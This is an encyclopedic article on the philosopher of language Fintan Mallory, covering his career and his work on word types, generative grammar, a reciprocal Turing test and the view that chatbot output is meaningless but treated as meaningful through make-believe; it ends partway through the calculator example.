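# Fintan Mallory: career and work in the philosophy of language

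## Career from London to Oslo and Durham

Fintan Mallory is a philosopher of language and an assistant professor at Durham University in England. Mallory writes about what words are, why linguists' grammars take the form they do, and machines that produce language. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) defends the view that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, though people can treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe. Mallory has since written about the vocabulary people use to talk about AI and about the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind modern chatbots.

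Mallory's work spans two fields with similar names. Philosophers of language have traditionally studied meaning and reference, while philosophers of linguistics examine linguistics as they would any other science, asking what its subject matter is, what form its theories should take and what counts as data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) makes this distinction but allows for many borderline topics. Most of Mallory's early papers belong to the philosophy of linguistics, whereas the question of whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything belongs to the philosophy of language.

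### Background concepts

In a 2020 paper, Mallory argued against the common philosophical view that word types are abstract objects, something like numbers. A type is a word that can occur again and again, and a token is a particular spoken, signed or written occurrence of it. "The dog chased the cat" contains five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. The paper's abstract appears on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

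A generative grammar, in the tradition of the linguist Noam Chomsky, is an explicit system of rules meant to describe what speakers know when they know a language. English speakers can tell, without being taught, that "I showed my pass to the guard" and "I showed the guard my pass" mean much the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains one generative analysis in which both sentences start from the same underlying structure and a rule that moves phrases produces the second wording. Linguists in this tradition usually also claim that children learn languages so reliably because they already have tacit, unlearned knowledge of what all human languages share.

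The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. A semantic theory records such facts. Metasemantics studies what makes expressions mean what they do, so a metasemantic theory has to explain what about English and German speakers gives the same four letters such different meanings. Two popular answers appeal to what speakers intend to communicate and to the conventions of their community.

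A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce new text. A phone keyboard does this on a small scale when it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you". A chatbot built on a language model predicts one piece of text at a time, adding each piece to the text so far, until it has a whole reply. Engineers also call these pieces "tokens", in a different sense from the philosophers'. This procedure doesn't obviously involve intending to tell anyone anything or following a convention. Anyone who holds one of the popular metasemantic theories therefore has to explain how a chatbot can give a correct and useful answer, and Mallory's 2023 paper starts from that difficulty.

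### Doctoral work at King's College London

Mallory received a PhD from King's College London in 2019, according to Durham University's staff profile, *Dr Fintan Mallory*. Mallory had joined the London Arts and Humanities Partnership (LAHP), a doctoral training consortium, in 2015–16 with a project titled "Is Language a Complex System?" The project's abstract is in LAHP's student profile, *Fintan Mallory*.

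Mallory investigated the claim that the structure of natural language is a product of self-organisation. Self-organisation produces order without a plan, as when walkers taking the easiest line across a lawn gradually wear a path. Languages may have acquired their regularities in a similar way, as generations of speakers adjusted to one another. Mallory wanted to know whether this was a substantive claim about language or "mere rhetoric", and proposed to find out by examining the philosophical commitments hidden in the mathematical idealisations that researchers use to represent linguistic structure.

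If linguistic structure can arise from interaction between speakers, less of it needs a biological explanation, and the Chomskyan case for unlearned linguistic knowledge is weaker. Mallory set out to examine whether self-organisation has this effect. The abstract contains no conclusion, as one would expect from a student just starting out, and both the title and the argument may have changed before 2019.

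The abstract lists machine learning, along with philosophy and linguistics, among the fields Mallory planned to draw on. Mallory, a student in 2015, hoped to learn something about human language from machine learning, and was not yet addressing whether machines themselves could say anything.

Mallory also held teaching posts at King's and at St Catherine's College, Oxford. Durham University gives no dates for either.

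### Oslo and the "Information Age" project

After King's and Oxford, Mallory was a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Oslo. The start date is uncertain, but Mallory was very probably there by the end of 2021. The journal *Erkenntnis* accepted Mallory's *Why is Generative Grammar Recursive?* (2023) on 7 November 2021 and put it online later that month, well before it appeared in a numbered issue. Oslo's research archive added the paper in March 2022, with a record that lists Mallory in the university's department of philosophy, classics, and the history of art and ideas.

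A large project on language and technology, "Meaning and Communication in the Information Age", was then under way there. It ran from 1 August 2020 to 31 July 2024, funded by the Research Council of Norway (grant 303201). Its principal investigator, according to the University of Hong Kong grant record *New Frontiers of Speech*, was Rachel Sterken, a philosopher who worked at Oslo and later at the University of Hong Kong. The University of Oslo lists Eliot Michaelson of King's College London and Jessica Pepp of Uppsala University as partners.

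The three had organised a workshop on online speech acts in Uppsala in February 2019, to discuss whether sharing, tweeting and liking differ from older ways of communicating only in scale or also in kind. A second workshop, on difficulties in communicating online, followed in Oslo that June. A sister project at Uppsala was funded by the Swedish Research Council. According to Uppsala University's *New Frontiers of Speech*, its working hypothesis was that online media may force philosophers to rethink or replace some of their central notions, including communicative intentions.

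The Oslo researchers called their project's central thesis "revisionism". Revisionists hold that digital technology has substantially changed the nature of linguistic meaning and communication, and that many existing concepts and theories therefore need revision. The Research Council of Norway's Norwegian summary, unlike its English one, includes a weaker alternative, that the technology may only have revealed that meaning and communication were never as philosophers supposed. If technology changed communication, the old theories may have been true when philosophers devised them; otherwise they were always false, and chatbots are a counterexample that drew attention to the error.

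The researchers seem more committed to revisionism in the funding record than on the university's web page. On the web page they set out to discover which phenomena might motivate it, while in the funding record they aim to develop revisionist models, having taken seriously the possibility that the thesis is true.

Their research began with small questions, such as what a hashtag means and whether it is part of the sentence it follows or a label added at the end. They also asked about the felicity conditions of new kinds of speech act, meaning the conditions under which an act performed in words succeeds. Only someone with the right authority can open a meeting by declaring it open, but it is much less clear what makes a "like" count as an endorsement. Other questions were whether the internet has changed what it is to assert something, and whether the philosopher's notion of context still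 works, since "It's raining here now" is easy to interpret across a table but harder on a forum that strangers will read years later.

Two of the researchers' questions were about machines. They asked how to account for the content of the "speech" (scare quotes in the original) that bots and AI systems produce, and whether bots can lie or mislead. The answer to the second question depends partly on the first. On the usual account, a liar asserts something they believe to be false. If a bot has no beliefs, or its words have no content, it cannot lie in this sense, even if a customer is badly misled by trusting it. The funding record connects these questions with practical matters such as responsibility for online speech and the regulation of deceptive communication. Mallory's chatbot paper, which lists an Oslo affiliation, is directly relevant to the question about content.

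### ConceptLab

Oslo was also home to ConceptLab, a research group on conceptual engineering, which is the assessment and improvement of concepts. Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language who moved to Oslo in 2015, was one of its directors and led its main project, according to his University of Oslo staff page. That project ran from 2016 to 2021 on a "Toppforsk" grant, again from the Research Council of Norway.

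The guiding idea is that an inquiry can fail because it asks its questions in the wrong terms. ConceptLab's *Our research themes* gives the separation of weight from mass as a past success. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on Earth but has the same mass, and a physicist with one concept for both could not state this fact properly. Social concepts may need the same treatment. Armies now hire civilian contractors for work that soldiers used to do, so it matters what "combatant" ought to mean, and the contractors' lives may depend on the answer. One can abandon a defective concept, repair it, split it into several or live with the defect.

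Conceptual engineering as a whole faces an old objection. Rudolf Carnap had recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones, and P. F. Strawson replied that this changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about the everyday concept. ConceptLab's working hypothesis was that a topic can stay the same even when what a word applies to changes. On this view, people who disagree over whether marriage should include same-sex couples are still disagreeing about marriage. Getting people to adopt a better concept is a separate problem, since nobody controls how a whole population uses a word. In his book *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen argues that conceptual engineering is "almost impossibly difficult".

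By the start of 2020, the group's interests had extended to AI. ConceptLab's *Events* lists a talk by Cappelen, "Making AI Interpretable", scheduled for that February.

The clearest link between Mallory and these groups is a workshop, "Communicating with AI", held in Oslo on 19 and 20 June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ConceptLab organized it with New Frontiers of Speech and a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. Sterken, Michaelson and Pepp spoke first, on what they called the alignment problem in human-AI communication. Mallory spoke next, presenting "What Do Word Embeddings 'Mean'?" A word embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. Cappelen and Josh Dever, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, closed the meeting.

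ConceptLab's list of speakers gives Mallory's affiliation as "Oslo" and Matthew McKeever's as "ConceptLab". This suggests that Mallory was not a member of the group, but it is not conclusive, since the same list puts Cappelen under Hong Kong. The Oslo project's public description mentions no postdoctoral fellows, so it doesn't show whether the project's grant paid for Mallory's post.

The association continued after the workshop. Cappelen and Sterken are the editors of an Oxford University Press volume, also called *Communicating with AI*, to which Mallory has contributed a chapter on large language models. In 2024 Mallory introduced a collection of papers in the journal *Philosophy* on online communication, which is almost exactly the Oslo project's subject. Mallory seems to have worked among these people and on their questions, whatever the formal arrangement was.

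### Durham

Mallory moved to Durham sometime between the summer of 2023 and the summer of 2024. The journal *Ergo* accepted the chatbot paper on 1 August 2023 and published it on 17 November, with an Oslo address for Mallory. The *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* received Mallory's next article, *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level* (2024), in March 2024, accepted it in May and published it with a Durham address. Durham's repository added Mallory's earlier papers in late July. The affiliations can't date the move more precisely, because authors sometimes keep an old address on work they finished before moving, or update it in proof.

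At Durham, Mallory also leads the philosophy department's work on equality, diversity and inclusion. According to the staff profile, Mallory still studies how a mind might represent a grammar, and now also studies how deep neural networks come to represent the world, in what sense they do so, and how far this depends on a network's architecture and the settings its engineers choose before training.

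Social philosophy has become a third strand of Mallory's work. He asks whom new technologies will empower or marginalise, and how they will affect the relationship between capital and labour. This work also extends beyond technology. "Inquisitive injustice", published in *Philosophical Studies*, concerns the power to decide which questions a conversation takes up, and how social standing lets some speakers set the agenda while others cannot get their questions onto it.

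## Early work on words and generative grammar

Mallory published two papers about words in 2020 and two about grammar over the next four years. A recurring complaint in them is that linguists and philosophers often mistake a convenient feature of a theory of language, such as the assumption that there is no longest sentence, for a fact about language itself.

### Words as actions

Suppose three people produce the English word "book". Ann says it, Ben writes it on a label, and Cara spells it out with her fingers. These three tokens, a sound, some ink and a series of hand shapes, share no physical property that would explain why they are all the same word. The usual answer is that each token instantiates or represents a single abstract object, the word type. On this view, knowing English is largely a matter of knowing such objects.

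In *Linguistic types are capacity-individuated action-types*, Mallory (2020) rejects this answer. On Mallory's view, a word type is a kind of action, distinguished from other such kinds by the capacity that people manifest in performing it. Ann, Ben and Cara did the same thing by different means, much as one can vote by raising a hand or by posting a ballot. To know a language is to have the capacities that these actions require. The view is attractive partly because it avoids the familiar puzzle of how anybody could come to know abstract objects, which have no location and no effects.

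It is hard to say which capacity the three people share. If the capacities are skills with the tongue, the pen and the fingers, there are three of them and so three words. A small child who can say "book" but can't yet write has one skill without the others. The shared capacity must therefore be more general, but calling it the capacity to produce the word "book" is circular, since the capacity was supposed to explain what the word is. People who understand a grandparent's language but can't speak it are also a hard case. They seem to know much of the language but lack the capacity to perform most of its actions, unless understanding counts as an action.

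Originalists such as Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye also reject abstract types, but they identify a word by its origin. On their view, a word begins when somebody coins it and continues as people pick it up from one another, and its spelling, sound and meaning can all change without making it a different word. Gasparri (2016), in *Originalism About Word Types*, imagines two isolated communities in New England that each coin the verb "blurk" and, by coincidence, give it the same meaning, pronunciation and grammar. An originalist has to count two words because there were two coinings. But children who learn "blurk" have no access to its history, so the history can't affect how their minds classify it.

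Originalism also seems to make the time when a word was coined essential to it. Had Pasteur's methods caught on some years later, people would presumably still have coined "pasteurize", but for an originalist it would have been a different word that looked the same. Gasparri thinks originalism can survive these cases, because historians of language and grammarians sort words for different purposes. In *A Pluralistic Theory of Wordhood*, Gasparri (2020) argues more generally that several conceptions of a word are acceptable and that none is uniquely correct. Mallory's view most naturally implies that there is one word "blurk", as grammarians would count it, because the two communities have acquired the same ability.

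Another view is that types are concrete. Concretists face the productivity objection. Two strangers on different continents may utter the same long sentence, which nobody has uttered before, with no causal chain connecting their utterances. It seems that only a shared form can make the utterances tokens of one sentence, and a form again looks like an abstract object. In *A Uniform, Concretist Metaphysics for Linguistic Types*, Lando rejects the compromise of treating words as concrete and sentences as abstract, and extends concretism to every linguistic type.

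Treating words as kinds of action handles the case of the two strangers better, since people who have never met can both whistle. But a defender of the standard view will ask whether a kind of action is just another abstract object. Mallory's best reply is probably that capacities belong to particular people at particular times, so a theory of words can start with those people and needn't posit anything outside space and time.

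The closest rival to Mallory's view comes from Collins (2023), in *Internalist priorities in a philosophy of words*. Collins argues that the structure of a phrase exists only in the mind of whoever produces or interprets it. "Old men and women" can mean old people of both sexes, or old men together with women of any age. The sounds and letters are the same, in the same order, on both readings, and only the grouping differs. Collins concludes that a science of language needs entries in speakers' long-term memory but doesn't need words in addition to them. Everyday remarks about words can still be true, just as remarks about the sky can be true although no science has to treat the sky as an object. If the wind etched a familiar word in the sand, a passer-by could read it, but the wind would lack the competence to produce a word. A similar question arises about chatbot text.

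Mallory and Collins both explain words by appeal to something internal to speakers. But Mallory thinks a word is something a speaker does, often in public, and that two speakers can do exactly the same thing. Collins denies that two speakers ever have strictly the same word, and thinks people only judge that the speakers' internal states are alike enough for the purpose at hand. The argument about structure is a serious problem for anyone who identifies words with sounds or marks, but less of one for Mallory, who already appeals to the capacity behind them.

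### Reconstructed words and prehistoric lives

Abstract word types also create problems for the study of prehistory. Linguists compare words such as English "father", Latin "pater" and Sanskrit "pitár-" to reconstruct Proto-Indo-European, their unwritten ancestor. Linguistic palaeontologists then use the reconstructed vocabulary to infer how its speakers lived. Many archaeologists distrust this method. In *The Case Against Linguistic Palaeontology*, Mallory (2021) concludes that the method's defenders and critics have both overstated their case.

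The main example is the dispute over where the speakers of Proto-Indo-European came from. One hypothesis is that they were herders on the steppe north of the Caspian Sea, whose language began to split up around 4500–3500 BCE. The other is that they were farmers in what is now Turkey, and that the split came between 7000 and 6000 BCE. Linguists have reconstructed five terms connected with wheeled transport, including two for "wheel", and archaeologists date the first wheeled vehicles to about 4000 BCE. If the speakers had words for vehicle wheels before they dispersed, they can't have dispersed two thousand years before such vehicles existed, so the evidence favors the steppe hypothesis.

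Mallory points out that linguists can't infer directly from a reconstructed word that the thing it names existed, because some of the best-attested reconstructions are names of gods, and English has the word "unicorn". To repair the inference, Mallory uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense, the way it presents something, and its reference, the thing itself. Linguists reconstruct a sense and, if the word isn't mythological, infer that its speakers were acquainted with whatever it refers to.

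Each step can still go wrong. Words for new technology tend to travel with the technology, so Yoruba "kọmputa" and Albanian "kompjuter" aren't evidence of a common ancestor whose speakers had computers. The reconstructed word for "wheel" may have meant a potter's wheel. The lack of a reconstructed word is even weaker evidence. Linguists have no Proto-Indo-European word for "eyelash", but its speakers presumably had eyelashes. Linguists also can't work backwards through changes of meaning as they can through changes of sound, because changes of meaning aren't regular enough. The Old English ancestor of "deer" meant any wild animal, but linguists can infer little about other words from how its meaning narrowed.

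Mallory regards these as problems of evidence, not of principle. Linguistic palaeontologists look for the best explanation of the words that survive, much as archaeologists do with objects. This seems right as a defence of the method's legitimacy, but it doesn't settle how far to trust any particular reconstruction. Mallory concedes that nobody has an objective way to assign probabilities to the rival explanations of "wheel".

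Critics have also objected that a reconstructed word, unlike a pot, is something linguists made up. Mallory treats a reconstruction as a model of what a past community was able to think and talk about. The model is abstract and idealised, as scientific models usually are, but it is a mistake to infer that the language was abstract too. Another possible answer comes from the philosopher Linda Wetzel's view that languages are abstract types, since a reconstruction could then stand for a type that exists whether or not anyone reconstructs it. Mallory rejects this answer because abstract types have no date or location, and the dispute is about when and where people spoke this language.

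Subotić, in *Semantic Internalism and Externalism in Paleolinguistics*, accepts Mallory's moderate verdict but objects to the use of Frege. Subotić argues that if descriptions in speakers' heads determine what their words refer to, linguists have to imagine idealised prehistoric speakers who knew their language as a modern expert does. Subotić prefers externalism, on which meaning depends partly on causal links between speakers and their surroundings. Linguists would then have to check their reconstructions against artefacts. For example, the word for "horse" may have referred to wild horses or to tame ones, and researchers could ask which objects and rituals they would expect to find in each case.

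The criticism is only partly fair, because Mallory does consider externalism in the paper. Mallory grants that if externalism is true, nobody can recover what a prehistoric word referred to without an account of how its speakers came into contact with the thing, and leaves that account to archaeologists. The two philosophers therefore give much the same practical advice. They differ mainly over whether a reconstruction models speakers' conceptual abilities alone or those abilities as their environment shaped them.

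### Why grammars are recursive

A grammar is recursive, in the sense Mallory uses in *Why is Generative Grammar Recursive?*, if it contains an operation that can apply to its own output. Four rules are enough to show how this works:

- A sentence is a name followed by a verb phrase.
- A name is "Mary" or "John".
- A verb phrase can be "sleeps".
- A verb phrase can also be "thinks that" followed by a sentence.

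The first three rules give "John sleeps". The fourth turns that sentence into the verb phrase "thinks that John sleeps", and the first rule turns this into "Mary thinks that John sleeps". These last two steps can be repeated on the new sentence, and so on without end. Without the fourth rule, the grammar gives only "Mary sleeps" and "John sleeps".

Linguists commonly argue that people's knowledge of their language must involve a recursive device, because a language contains infinitely many sentences and a finite mind can represent an infinite set only with such a device. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Mallory finds this argument unconvincing and holds that it wasn't the original reason for including recursion in generative grammar.

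Mallory questions the premise that languages are infinite. In 1956 Chomsky assumed this because it made grammars simpler. By 2000 he was calling infinity the most elementary property of the language faculty, and so something for linguists to explain. Physicists who model a surface as frictionless don't then try to explain how real surfaces could lack friction. If infinity is a similar simplification, it shows at most that linguists' models need recursion, and speakers' minds may not use it.

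The usual proof that languages are infinite is that one can lengthen any sentence by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it. Mallory agrees with the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz that this proof assumes what it is meant to prove, because it takes for granted that the result is always another sentence, however long it gets.

Most linguists would probably be content with a weaker premise, that there are far too many sentences for anyone to memorise. Mallory replies that the same is true of much else. There are at least around 10^120 possible chess games of 40 moves, and no clear limit on how many dances people could perform or bagels they could bake. Either all these abilities require recursion, or recursion becomes necessary at some number of possibilities that nobody has specified. A defender could accept that chess is recursive too, since a player applies the same rules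 to each position that earlier moves produced. But they would then have to give up the idea that the number of sentences makes language unlike every other human ability, which was much of the argument's appeal for some of Chomsky's followers.

Mallory traces the original reason for generative grammar to Chomsky's complaints about traditional grammars. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen wrote a grammar of English in English, so only a reader who already knew English could use it. Jespersen used English as a metalanguage, a language for describing a language. If knowing English consisted in having a grammar stated in some metalanguage in the mind, a speaker would first have to know that metalanguage, which would need a grammar of its own, and so on. In the 1960s Chomsky repeatedly objected that traditional grammars relied on the reader's "intuition", and he defined a generative grammar as one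 that makes the reader's contribution explicit.

Mallory traces the worry about metalanguages to the linguist Zellig Harris. Harris reasoned that people can't have defined the first language into existence, because they would have needed a language to do it in, so linguistic structure must have emerged gradually through self-organisation. Mallory had set out to examine this idea as a doctoral student in *Is Language a Complex System?* Mallory now finds Harris's argument inconclusive, since deliberate definition isn't the only alternative to gradual growth.

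Recursive rules stop Chomsky's regress because a machine can follow them without understanding anything. To apply the four rules above, it only has to replace some symbols with others. Here Mallory relies on Alan Turing, who broke rule-following down into steps so simple that a physical device could carry them out. Although such a device can be described in words, it doesn't have to read the description to work, so the explanation of what it is to know a language can end in something that isn't itself a language.

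This argument is better than the one from infinity, but it has a gap. The regress stops because the rules are mechanical, and mechanical rules needn't apply to their own output. A machine could run the grammar just as well without the fourth rule. Mallory's reasoning therefore supports grammars that a machine could run more than it supports recursion in the sense of sentences within sentences. The history is also more complicated than Mallory suggests. The passages about the reader's intuition date from 1961 onwards, while the remark from 1956 gives a more practical reason for recursion, that a grammar without it would be "prohibitively complex".

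Mallory concedes that recursion is only one way to end the regress. A neural network might store grammatical constraints as lists of numbers, with no statements to interpret. Mallory also grants that most linguists took up generative grammar because it described languages well, whatever its philosophical merits.

### Grammar and Marr's levels

If a machine could run a grammar, one might expect that brains run one. Many linguists express this idea in the terms of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, one says what the register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. It adds, and addition suits shopping because the order of the items doesn't affect the bill and buying nothing costs nothing. At the algorithmic level,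 one says how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them. At the implementation level, one describes the circuits that carry out those steps.

Mallory argues that generative grammar doesn't belong at any of Marr's three levels of analysis. In 1982 Marr cited Chomsky's grammar as a true computational theory. Chomsky agreed in a book published the same year, and most linguists still hold this view.

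One reason is that Marr's computational level describes what a system does, its performance, whereas Chomsky's grammars describe competence, what a speaker knows. A linguist's derivation of a sentence isn't an event in time, and it would be an odd account of listening if it were. Take "What did the kitten swallow?" In a typical derivation "what" begins as the object of "swallow", and a later step moves it to the front. The derivation thus starts at what will be the end of the sentence, while a listener starts with "what". It also starts with words that already carry grammatical labels, which a listener has to work out. (Mallory's own account of words as actions is compatible with this distinction, since people keep their capacity to speak while they are silent.)

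Mallory's other reason concerns what makes an answer correct. One plus one is two whatever a cash register displays, so a shopkeeper can tell when the register is broken. But on the usual generative view, a sentence has its structure because speakers' mental grammars give it that structure, so there is no independent fact for a grammar to get wrong. People can still make mistakes by the standard of their own grammar, but it makes no sense to say the grammar itself computes the wrong function. By contrast, nobody thinks the world has three dimensions because the visual system represents it that way.

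Chomsky has not been consistent about whether Marr's levels apply to grammar. In 1995 he said they don't apply at all, but in a 2016 book he and Robert Berwick endorsed them. In 2023 Chomsky and several colleagues placed grammar at the computational level but denied that any algorithm corresponds to it, on the ground that knowledge isn't a process. Accepting this last position could make the disagreement with Mallory largely verbal. But it would also mean giving up the prospect of finding the algorithm and then the brain circuits that run it, which was partly why linguists liked the comparison with Marr.

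The linguist Manfred Krifka defends the usual view more directly. Krifka sees no reason to reserve Marr's levels for systems with inputs and outputs, and compares a grammar to Peano's axioms, a short list of principles from which the facts of arithmetic follow. Mallory replies that axioms are only marks until somebody supplies rules for using them, and that they need a language of their own, which brings back the regress from the recursion paper. A system that computes sums, such as a cash register, also doesn't have to be able to prove anything from axioms.

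Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot instead treat a grammar as an abstract description of parsing, the process by which a listener works out the structure of a sentence. Parsing is something people do, so it fits Marr's scheme, but Mallory objects that their account turns a theory of competence into a theory of performance. The account also still faces the problem that derivations start at the wrong end.

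Mallory thinks the most promising proposal is that a grammar describes stored information that a listener's parsing process uses. Linguists in Chomsky's current framework posit an operation called "merge", which joins two items into a larger one. For example, it joins "the" and "dog" into "the dog", then "likes" and "the dog" into "likes the dog". In Edward Stabler's computer model of parsing, merge is used to determine which grammatical features each word must carry, but the parser never runs it. Once the words have those features, the parser uses its own procedures. Mallory takes this as a hint that merge may be a device for working out how the brain organises information about words, rather than something the brain does. John Collins, who denies that linguistics needs words, has defended a similar anti-realism about computation in grammar.

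The neuroscientist Angela Friederici has assembled considerable evidence that merge takes place in part of Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. If merge isn't an event, it can't take place anywhere, and Mallory suggests that such studies detect parsing or some other use of language. Chomsky has endorsed Friederici's findings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that grammatical operations don't occur in time.

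Mallory presents anti-realism as a way to make sense of what linguists already do, but the view still has problems. If merge never builds a sentence in anyone's head, it is unclear why the brain should store exactly the features that merge would need, rather than features that make parsing efficient. Linguists also argue about whether merge joins only two items at a time, and an anti-realist has to explain what evidence could settle that dispute if nobody performs the operation.

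## How Mallory came to write on chatbots

### The reciprocal Turing test

Three years before the chatbot paper, Mallory was already writing about machines that talk. In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator takes it for the person. *In Defence of a Reciprocal Turing Test* (Mallory 2020) proposes that all the contestants, human and machine, should judge one another.

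Mallory argues that fooling somebody isn't enough to show that a machine is intelligent. People often argue with online chatbots believing they are arguing with a person, and when they learn the truth they don't conclude that the bot was intelligent. Turing's game also relies on an ability that it never tests in the machine. The interrogator needs no expertise but must be able to tell a thinking being from a mere mechanism, and a machine with human-like intelligence should be able to do the same. Intelligence is like friendship in this respect, because two people are friends only if each takes the other for a friend. Redness is different, since a tomato can be red without recognising red in anything else.

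Being a good judge isn't enough either. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots, tells people from machines, but even a perfect one wouldn't be intelligent. Mallory adds that if you recognise someone as intelligent, you should also accept their judgement of who else is. (Mallory's cat does badly by this standard, because it seems to think the robot vacuum cleaner is intelligent.)

The test would resemble speed dating. Each pair of contestants would have two private five-minute conversations, and at the end everyone would say who they thought was human. If only one pair talked at a time, n contestants would need 5n(n − 1) minutes, which is seven and a half hours for ten contestants.

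Critics of Turing's game often complain that it ignores self-consciousness. Mallory replies that if A and B recognise each other, and A accepts B's judgements, then A must recognise A too. Mallory concedes that this isn't a proof, since people tend to withdraw their recognition when they learn they were talking to a machine. The weaker claim is that self-awareness would best explain a machine's success, because the machine would have to keep track of its own past remarks and distinguish them from everyone else's.

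A contestant passes if its judgements cohere with the others', so it could presumably pass by sharing their mistakes. Mallory acknowledges that people have sometimes refused to recognise whole groups of other people as intelligent. Walsh later made a similar proposal in *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), partly to make the test harder to pass by simple deception.

Mallory was more open in 2020 than in 2023 to the idea that machines can use words meaningfully. Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson had objected that a machine's words refer to nothing unless the machine has the right causal contact with the world. In 2020, Mallory replied that Turing expected the machine to learn its language from a teacher, as a child does, and that nobody can check the history of a pen pal's words either. In the 2023 paper on chatbots, Mallory treats much the same objection as a serious reason to think that bots produce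 no meaningful words. The two positions are compatible, since the chatbots of 2023 had not been taught language the way a child is.

The Oslo project probably helped lead Mallory to write on chatbots. In the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, Mallory thanks Rachel Sterken, Eliot Michaelson and Jessica Pepp, and says the project's Norwegian grant supported the work. Mallory's answer is conservative compared with the project's revisionism, because Mallory tries to explain chatbots without changing existing theories of meaning.

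### The problem of bot speech

Mallory uses "chatbot" for any technology that generates text or speech in an existing language, from a scripted customer-service program to Siri or ChatGPT. The problem of bot speech is that people learn from chatbots even though nearly every major theory in metasemantics implies that what chatbots produce is meaningless. Mallory sets out three arguments for this conclusion.

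Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's links with the world and with other speakers. "Madrid" refers to Madrid because people have passed the name on since somebody first gave it to the city. Externalists argue that a chatbot isn't part of such a chain of speakers. Mallory notes that they seldom explain why training on a huge body of human writing doesn't make it part of one. One explanation draws on David Kaplan, who thought that each speaker must intend to repeat the word they picked up. With that explanation, the argument depends on speakers' intentions as much as on causal links.

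Intentionalists explain meaning in terms of speakers' intentions. On Paul Grice's account, to mean something is to intend to affect an audience's beliefs by getting them to recognise that intention. The argument is that chatbots have no such intentions, so they mean nothing by what they write.

Conventionalists say that speech has meaning because speakers follow social conventions. David Lewis held that one follows a convention only if one could have done otherwise, so driving on the left is conventional but the beating of a heart isn't. A bot only does what its program makes it do, so by this test it doesn't follow conventions. Many chatbots choose partly at random among likely words and so arguably could have produced others, but randomness isn't enough for following a convention, since a roulette wheel also produces random results without following one.

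None of these arguments depends on how the software works. Mallory also thinks they don't settle whether a neural network represents anything internally, since a parrot's brain may represent its surroundings even if the parrot's "hello" means nothing.

Mallory thinks an account of bot speech must meet two conditions. It must be descriptively adequate, meaning it explains how people actually treat chatbots, and they plainly don't treat the output as noise. It must also be epistemically adequate, meaning it allows people to gain knowledge from bots, as when someone learns from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou.

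In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a chapter for Cappelen and Sterken's volume, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) have since defended the intentionalist argument at length. They deny that a language model could do without its own intentions by deferring to human speakers. Like Mallory, they try to explain why the output seems meaningful and how people can gain knowledge from it.

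### Make-believe and Weizenbaum's secretary

Mallory's solution comes from Kendall Walton, a philosopher of art. For Walton, something is fictional if the players of some game of make-believe are supposed to imagine it. A prop is a real object whose features help determine what the players should imagine. Baker Street is a prop in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Because the real street is near Regent's Park, it is fictional that Holmes lived near the park, whether or not Conan Doyle wrote this.

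An object can be a prop even if nobody made it to be one. An actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a reader could enjoy much like any other story. Mallory treats chatbot text as the same kind of prop, with the user imagining that somebody has said it.

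People usually care about a prop only for the sake of the story, but in prop-oriented make-believe they use the pretence to learn about the real world. For example, if you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and find out where Crotone is.

The argument that people actually treat chatbots this way is an inference to the best explanation. If the output is meaningless and people treat it as meaningful, they seem to be either deluded or pretending. The usual evidence for delusion is a story about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. In the role of a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, it turned users' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could quickly induce "powerful delusional thinking"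 in normal people.

Mallory asks what else Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary would have believed if she had taken DOCTOR for a person. Presumably she would have thought that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life and that it was mainly interested in her relationships, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague to watch. She was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. On this reading, DOCTOR is a fictional character, and ELIZA is the program that produced the props.

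Unlike Weizenbaum, Mallory was not there, and admits this. The story is weak evidence anyway, because the secretary may have been neither deluded nor pretending. People who write in a diary want privacy too, and they needn't imagine that the diary is listening. Mallory relies more on readers' own experience of ticket-booking systems and virtual assistants, which few of them would describe as a series of delusions.

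### Siri's film times and the pocket calculator

Suppose you tell a friend, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm." On Mallory's view this is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything. Mallory borrows the philosopher Daniel Hoek's explanation of how such a remark can still be informative. Your friend wants to know when the film starts. The false assumption behind your remark, that Siri can say things, makes no difference to that question, so your friend can set the assumption aside and keep the part that gives the time.

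This explains how you can pass the information on, but not how you got it from the machine. After all, people can also pretend to get messages from a Ouija board. Mallory's main example of learning through pretence is a pocket calculator. Nobody wrote "2" in advance as the reply to "1 + 1", and the calculator doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. The arguments against bot speech should therefore apply to calculators too, but Mallory has never heard anyone object that a calculator lacks the right causal link to numbers.

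To use a calculator, you have to treat the marks on its display as numerals. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes people as asking calculators questions and getting answers, and Mallory takes this to be make-believe. The game of make-believe you play depends on your question. If you want to know which words a calculator can spell, you turn it upside down and read 0.7734 as "hello".

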